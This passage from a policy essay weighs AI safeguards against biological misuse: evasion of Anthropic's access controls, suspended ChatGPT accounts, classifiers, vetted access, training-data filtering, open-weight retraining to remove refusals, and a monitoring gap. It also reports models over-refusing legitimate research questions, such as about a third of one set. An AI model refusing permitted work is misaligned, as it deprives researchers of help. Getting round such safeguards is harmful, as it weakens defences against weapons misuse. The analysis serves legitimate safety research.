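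Anthropic did not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It concluded that states of concern have significant dual-use research under way, and that people connected with that research routinely get round Anthropic's access controls. It said it did not take the cases as evidence that Claude was contributing to an imminent biological threat. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a representative said the company did not know whether the work was "meant to be weaponised", but found a military institution's involvement concerning. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who had reviewed the report before publication, thought it gave real-world support to the concern that bad actors were covertly trying to use advanced AI.

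It does show covert use, but that is weak evidence of bad intent here. Anthropic doesn't offer its service in some of these countries, so a scientist there who wants to use Claude for anything, including vaccine research, has to hide their location. A military affiliation is also ambiguous, since armed forces study diseases partly to protect their soldiers.

Anthropic reasonably argues that intent is hard to judge because a sophisticated group will present its work as ordinary research, and the scientists doing it may not know what it is for. The Soviet weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed that their work was basic or defensive science. But if a hidden programme would also look harmless, a harmless appearance can't reassure anyone, and every legitimate laboratory in the same field starts to look suspicious. Investigators would need evidence from outside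 the chat records, such as inspections or intelligence about the institution, to tell a legitimate laboratory from a hidden programme.

Anthropic chose the five cases because they were notable, so they also don't show how common such work is. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

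The experts in the survey that Bettelheim and Owens cite thought that AI's main danger was lowering the barrier for less skilled people and states, but the users in Anthropic's cases were working scientists, some with laboratories and colleagues to help them. GovAI's calculation leaves out state programmes. In the three-factor formula, these scientists would probably have a high chance of adequate information before using a chatbot, and the open question is how much a model adds. Anthropic based its judgement that Claude's help was limited in the second case on its own reading of the exchanges, and had no similar scientist working without Claude for comparison.

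### The suspended ChatGPT accounts

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). The newspaper's sources included current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers and weapons researchers. Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers accurate. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify the authorities. It told the newspaper that most requests concerned poisons, and that it refers cases to law enforcement when it considers the danger credible and real.

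It isn't clear how long it took to reach those hundreds. Pearl dates the requests to the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* describes them as coming in since that summer, which would spread them over about a year.

The more important problem is that asking about poisons isn't the same as trying to harm someone. The people who ask presumably include crime novelists, students, people testing the chatbot's limits and people made curious by a documentary. If 400 people asked and one in 200 was serious, two of them were serious; if the rate was one in 10,000, probably none were. We can't tell which rate is closer to the truth from the number of suspended accounts, and a ban shows only that someone broke OpenAI's rules, not what they intended to do.

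The count of suspended accounts may include many harmless people, and it could also miss some of the most dangerous ones. Anthropic argues that people who openly state a harmful purpose are usually not very sophisticated. A more careful person might disguise their purpose or run an open-weight model on their own computer, where no company would see the conversation.

Even when a chatbot's answers are accurate, its users might have found the same information elsewhere. Pearl mentions a report that members of the militant group Boko Haram had asked a chatbot for advice about their motorcycles before an attack, and remarks that a good book on motorcycling would probably have helped them too. The Decoder also leaves open whether chatbots create a new risk or just make existing material easier to find. The reviewers of the ChatGPT exchanges judged whether the answers were right, but neither account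 of the Journal's report describes any comparison with what similar people could have found using a search engine.

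## Whether restricting models helps when the sources are public

If a chatbot refuses to repeat information from the internet, the person who asked can still read it there. Critics of restrictions conclude that such refusals protect nobody and only hinder students and scientists.

The usual reply is that public information still takes time and effort to use. A printed telephone directory lists everyone in a city by surname. Someone who has only a number can find its owner by reading the whole book, but at one second per entry, 500,000 entries could take 139 hours. A second directory sorted by number contains nothing new, but finding the owner in it takes seconds. A city could sensibly restrict the second directory and leave the first in every library. A model that searches under every synonym and combines findings from separate papers is more like the second directory.

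This reply also limits what restrictions can achieve, because a refusal can deprive an attacker only of the model's uplift over the next best source. If Peppin and colleagues are right that models add almost nothing to what is on the internet, even a perfect safeguard would achieve very little. The limit varies with the material and is low for anything a keyword search of abstracts would find, as in the bioRxiv screening.

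The critics' two complaints are hard to combine, though. A refusal makes an honest researcher and an attacker alike look for the answer elsewhere. If that is trivial for the attacker, it should also be trivial for a virologist with a university login. A stronger version of the complaint is that a company may have to inconvenience many honest people to slow down a few dangerous ones.

### How the safeguards work

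In *refusal training*, a developer takes a model already trained on text and trains it further to decline certain requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. It can stop casual attempts at misuse, but it also blocks honest users when the model misclassifies their requests as harmful.

*Classifiers* are separate programs that read a model's requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. Anthropic designed its classifiers to block a narrow class of harmful information in real time. A developer can adjust a classifier without retraining the model, so protection can change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes such a change in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. BioTIER is a set of 542 biology prompts, including some that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and some that it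 should answer. Gemini's refusal rate on the prompts it should refuse rose from 46% to 74%, and nearly all the refusals now came from a filter around the model rather than the model itself.

A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may type the same question, and a classifier that has only the text can't tell them apart. Vetted access addresses this by checking who is asking. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have programmes that give approved users access to advanced capabilities. SecureBio's test assumes a similar arrangement, with a middle tier of topics that only verified researchers should be able to discuss. But vetting can't do much about an approved person who means harm, which is why Chan and colleagues single out insiders.

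Account monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations, so it can detect a worrying project even when each question seems harmless. It usually does so after the model has given some answers, and it doesn't resolve the uncertainty about intent that Anthropic faced in its five cases. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that the company chose to block that work without waiting for certainty. That choice will sometimes cut off legitimate scientists.

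Safeguards remain imperfect, and they can protect only the conversations they cover. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports an 11-month gap in Anthropic's coverage.

### Removing knowledge from a model that can look things up

Developers can also leave selected documents out of the training data, so that the model never learns their contents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by training several small language models from scratch, with the same design but different training text. For the most heavily filtered model, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with sensitive biology, which was 8% to 9% of the total. For another, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. The filtering added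 less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The researchers measured the effect with public multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge without containing it. They had to fix the questions first, because always picking the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. On a harder version without the answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not appear to lower their scores on unrelated subjects. They also withstood more than ten times as much retraining on the missing subject as models with earlier kinds of protection.

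O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models an open-book test. They used an AI model to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and supplied the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well on this test. Filtering had limited what they could recall, but they could still use information in the text they were given. A model that can browse might therefore find much of what its developer left out of the training data, if the material is online.

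In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues add that a model would probably offer limited uplift in such cases, because a person could use the same search tool directly. This repeats the objection about public sources, and it is only partly convincing. A search tool returns documents, while a model can also explain them, which is the help that worries Götting and Inglesby. The open-book test supplied the right abstract every time, so it measured reading rather than searching. A model that has never learned a field's vocabulary may search the literature badly, which this test wouldn't show.

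GPT-5.4's low score on LitQA2 without web search suggests that models remember few obscure facts, so filtering may also remove the kind of recall that matters least for the 2025 claim. A filter that covers a whole subject removes general understanding too, which probably matters more when a user wants an explanation or help with a failed experiment.

The team also tried *circuit breaking*, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. It stopped models from using the abstracts and worked better combined with filtering than alone, but no combination withstood every attack the team tried. Training models on deliberately false biology worked badly, and those models often scored higher on the sensitive questions than models trained with filtering alone. All these models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones and had not been trained as chatbots, so the results may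 not fully apply to commercial models.

More recent work aims for finer control. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering individual *tokens*, the words and word fragments that models process, rather than whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an experiment with the firm AE Studio in which a model stores each sensitive subject in its own removable compartment. With four compartments, one training run produces a model with 16 possible configurations. A developer could leave virology on for a vetted laboratory and off for everyone else. Deleting a compartment worked about as well as filtering the training data in models with up to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in any Claude product. It also warns that some dangerous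 abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

### Why companies acted without proof

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was one of several that year. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks for its user, as "high" capability in biology and chemistry, and called this a precaution. Google DeepMind warned that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the following months might reach the company's critical level for helping novices. In these three statements, all quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, no company claimed to have shown that a model had crossed a threshold.

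A safeguard can be worth having even without proof that a model is dangerous. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *H* the harm the safeguard would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm the safeguard itself does to other people. The safeguard is worth having if *pH* > *C*. If *H* is 200 times *C*, any chance above 0.5% is enough. An overly strict filter is also easier to correct than an overly loose one, because a company can't take back information the model has already given out.

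This argument's weakness is that nobody knows *H*. Someone who assumes a large enough catastrophe can justify almost any restriction, and GovAI's highest estimate of expected deaths is more than 100 times its lowest. *H* includes only the harm that the safeguard itself prevents, so it is smaller if an attacker can easily switch to something else.

In 2026 the companies' positions were still largely judgements of this kind. OpenAI treated all three of its GPT-5.6 models as High in biological and chemical risk. By November it had moved on to GPT-6.2. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes tests that have little to do with finding facts. In one, a model has to predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics, and in another it carries out simulated laboratory work.

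Anthropic went further than it had in 2025. According to the Indian Express, it said older models such as Claude Opus 4 could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research, but newer ones could handle far more complex work and so needed wider restrictions. This is consistent with the 2025 decision, which was about people with basic training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, also lists a change to the company's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

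Google DeepMind's safety rules now include "tracked" levels, at which the company assesses and reduces a risk that has become significant but not yet critical, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. These levels make it easier to act before there is proof. Like Anthropic's change of threshold, they also make ratings from different years harder to compare, because a new rating may reflect new rules as well as a more capable model.

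### What changes when anyone can download the model

Classifiers, vetting and account monitoring work only while the developer runs the model. People who download an open-weight model can run it without these safeguards and train it to stop refusing requests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI could not add protections to these two open-weight models or withdraw access to them after release. Leaving material out of the training data is therefore one of the few protections that can remain in place after a model is downloaded.

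OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of these models' training data. It also taught them to use a browsing tool, which makes them more useful and accurate. But judging by the open-book results, browsing probably weakens the filter's protection. To estimate the worst case, OpenAI retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology. Its internal safety group concluded that even this version did not reach High.

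OpenAI also found that at least one existing open model came close to the retrained version on most of the tests, and concluded that releasing its model would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. That may have been true, but the same reasoning made each of the five clock-repair chatbots look harmless, even though together they doubled the success rate.

Open models also make restrictions on other models less effective. In the earlier risk calculation, a model raised the chance of having adequate information from 0.20 to 0.40. A safeguard that stopped nine in ten of the people the model would have helped would lower that chance to 0.22. If half of the people it stopped switched to an equally good open model, the chance would be 0.31, and the safeguard would remove 45% of the increase instead of 90%.

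The value of restricting closed models therefore depends heavily on how good the open ones are. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to twelve months. Those estimates are general, and the gap may be different for dangerous biology. If it is the same, restrictions on closed models would delay access to these capabilities by up to a year. That delay could still be valuable if governments used it to improve other defences.

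Specialised AI tools for biology, like chatbots, are part of the problem. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that examined 57 leading tools in detail and found no correlation between how useful a tool might be for misuse and how freely available it was. Developers were apparently not restricting the riskier tools more than the others.

### What restrictions cost researchers

How much refusals hinder researchers depends heavily on what they ask. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026), a preprint by a single researcher at New York University, measured how often several models refused different sets of biology questions. Claude Opus 4.5 refused none of the routine research questions in the final test set. Mahato also gave it 104 pairs of questions, each with one harmless question and one it was supposed to refuse. It refused 92 of the questions it was supposed to refuse, but also 31 of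 the harmless ones.

On another set of legitimate questions, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. A model with no safeguards would also refuse none, so a lower refusal rate isn't necessarily better.

Mahato also placed two filters after Claude's own safeguards. In a test with 47 matched sets of questions, one filter did not change how well the whole system separated harmless questions from sensitive ones, and the other made the separation slightly worse. Claude had already refused every sensitive question, so there were none left for the filters to block. Someone who saw only the final result might have credited the filters with Claude's refusals.

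Mahato acknowledges several limits to his study. Independent experts had not confirmed the labels on the 104 pairs, and the questions were not a sample of what researchers actually ask. He tried to repeat the test with another company's model, but it was unavailable. He also did not measure any reduction in biological risk or any loss of research, so we can't tell from his data how long a refusal would have delayed a scientist's work.

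Later measurements suggest that better classifiers can reduce needless refusals. SecureBio found that the share of harmless and borderline questions Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7% between 29 October and 5 November 2026, while the model still refused about 99% of the prompts it should refuse. It also still declined more than four in ten of the questions that SecureBio thinks everyone should be able to ask. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's model answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones. OpenAI says that its later GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at both avoiding needless refusals and handling unsafe requests, but this is OpenAI's own assessment and covers all subjects.

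Vetted access could spare many researchers these refusals if it is quick and open to the people who need it. A professor at a large university can prove who she is more easily than a student, an independent scientist or someone in a country where the company doesn't operate can.

### Controls outside the model

Journals, funders and universities can review research before publication and ask scientists to leave out details that would mainly help someone do harm. This would keep the information from both models and search engines. But it does little about information that is already public, and reviewers would have to foresee what a reader might combine with the paper. For example, someone reviewing a study of fish oil and blood flow in 1980 would have had no reason to think of Raynaud's syndrome.

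Another option is to keep the most sensitive data in repositories that only approved researchers can use, as hospitals do with patient records. Leaving data out of a model's training would then work for longer, because fewer people could obtain the data and add it back. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left out viruses known to infect humans, but according to Chan and colleagues, other researchers later partly reversed the effect using data on such viruses. Restricting access would also slow research, which could do serious harm in a pandemic, when researchers need to share data quickly.

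Companies that make DNA to order can also screen the sequences and the customers. This screening works equally well whether a customer learned from a chatbot, a book or a colleague, even if every model is open. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it is where a digital design becomes a physical substance. They also warn that laboratories can increasingly make DNA on their own machines, and that screening for resemblance to known hazards has to keep up with AI design tools.

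The specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey estimated the combined effect of compulsory screening and stronger protections on models, so their forecast doesn't show how much of the benefit would come from restricting models.
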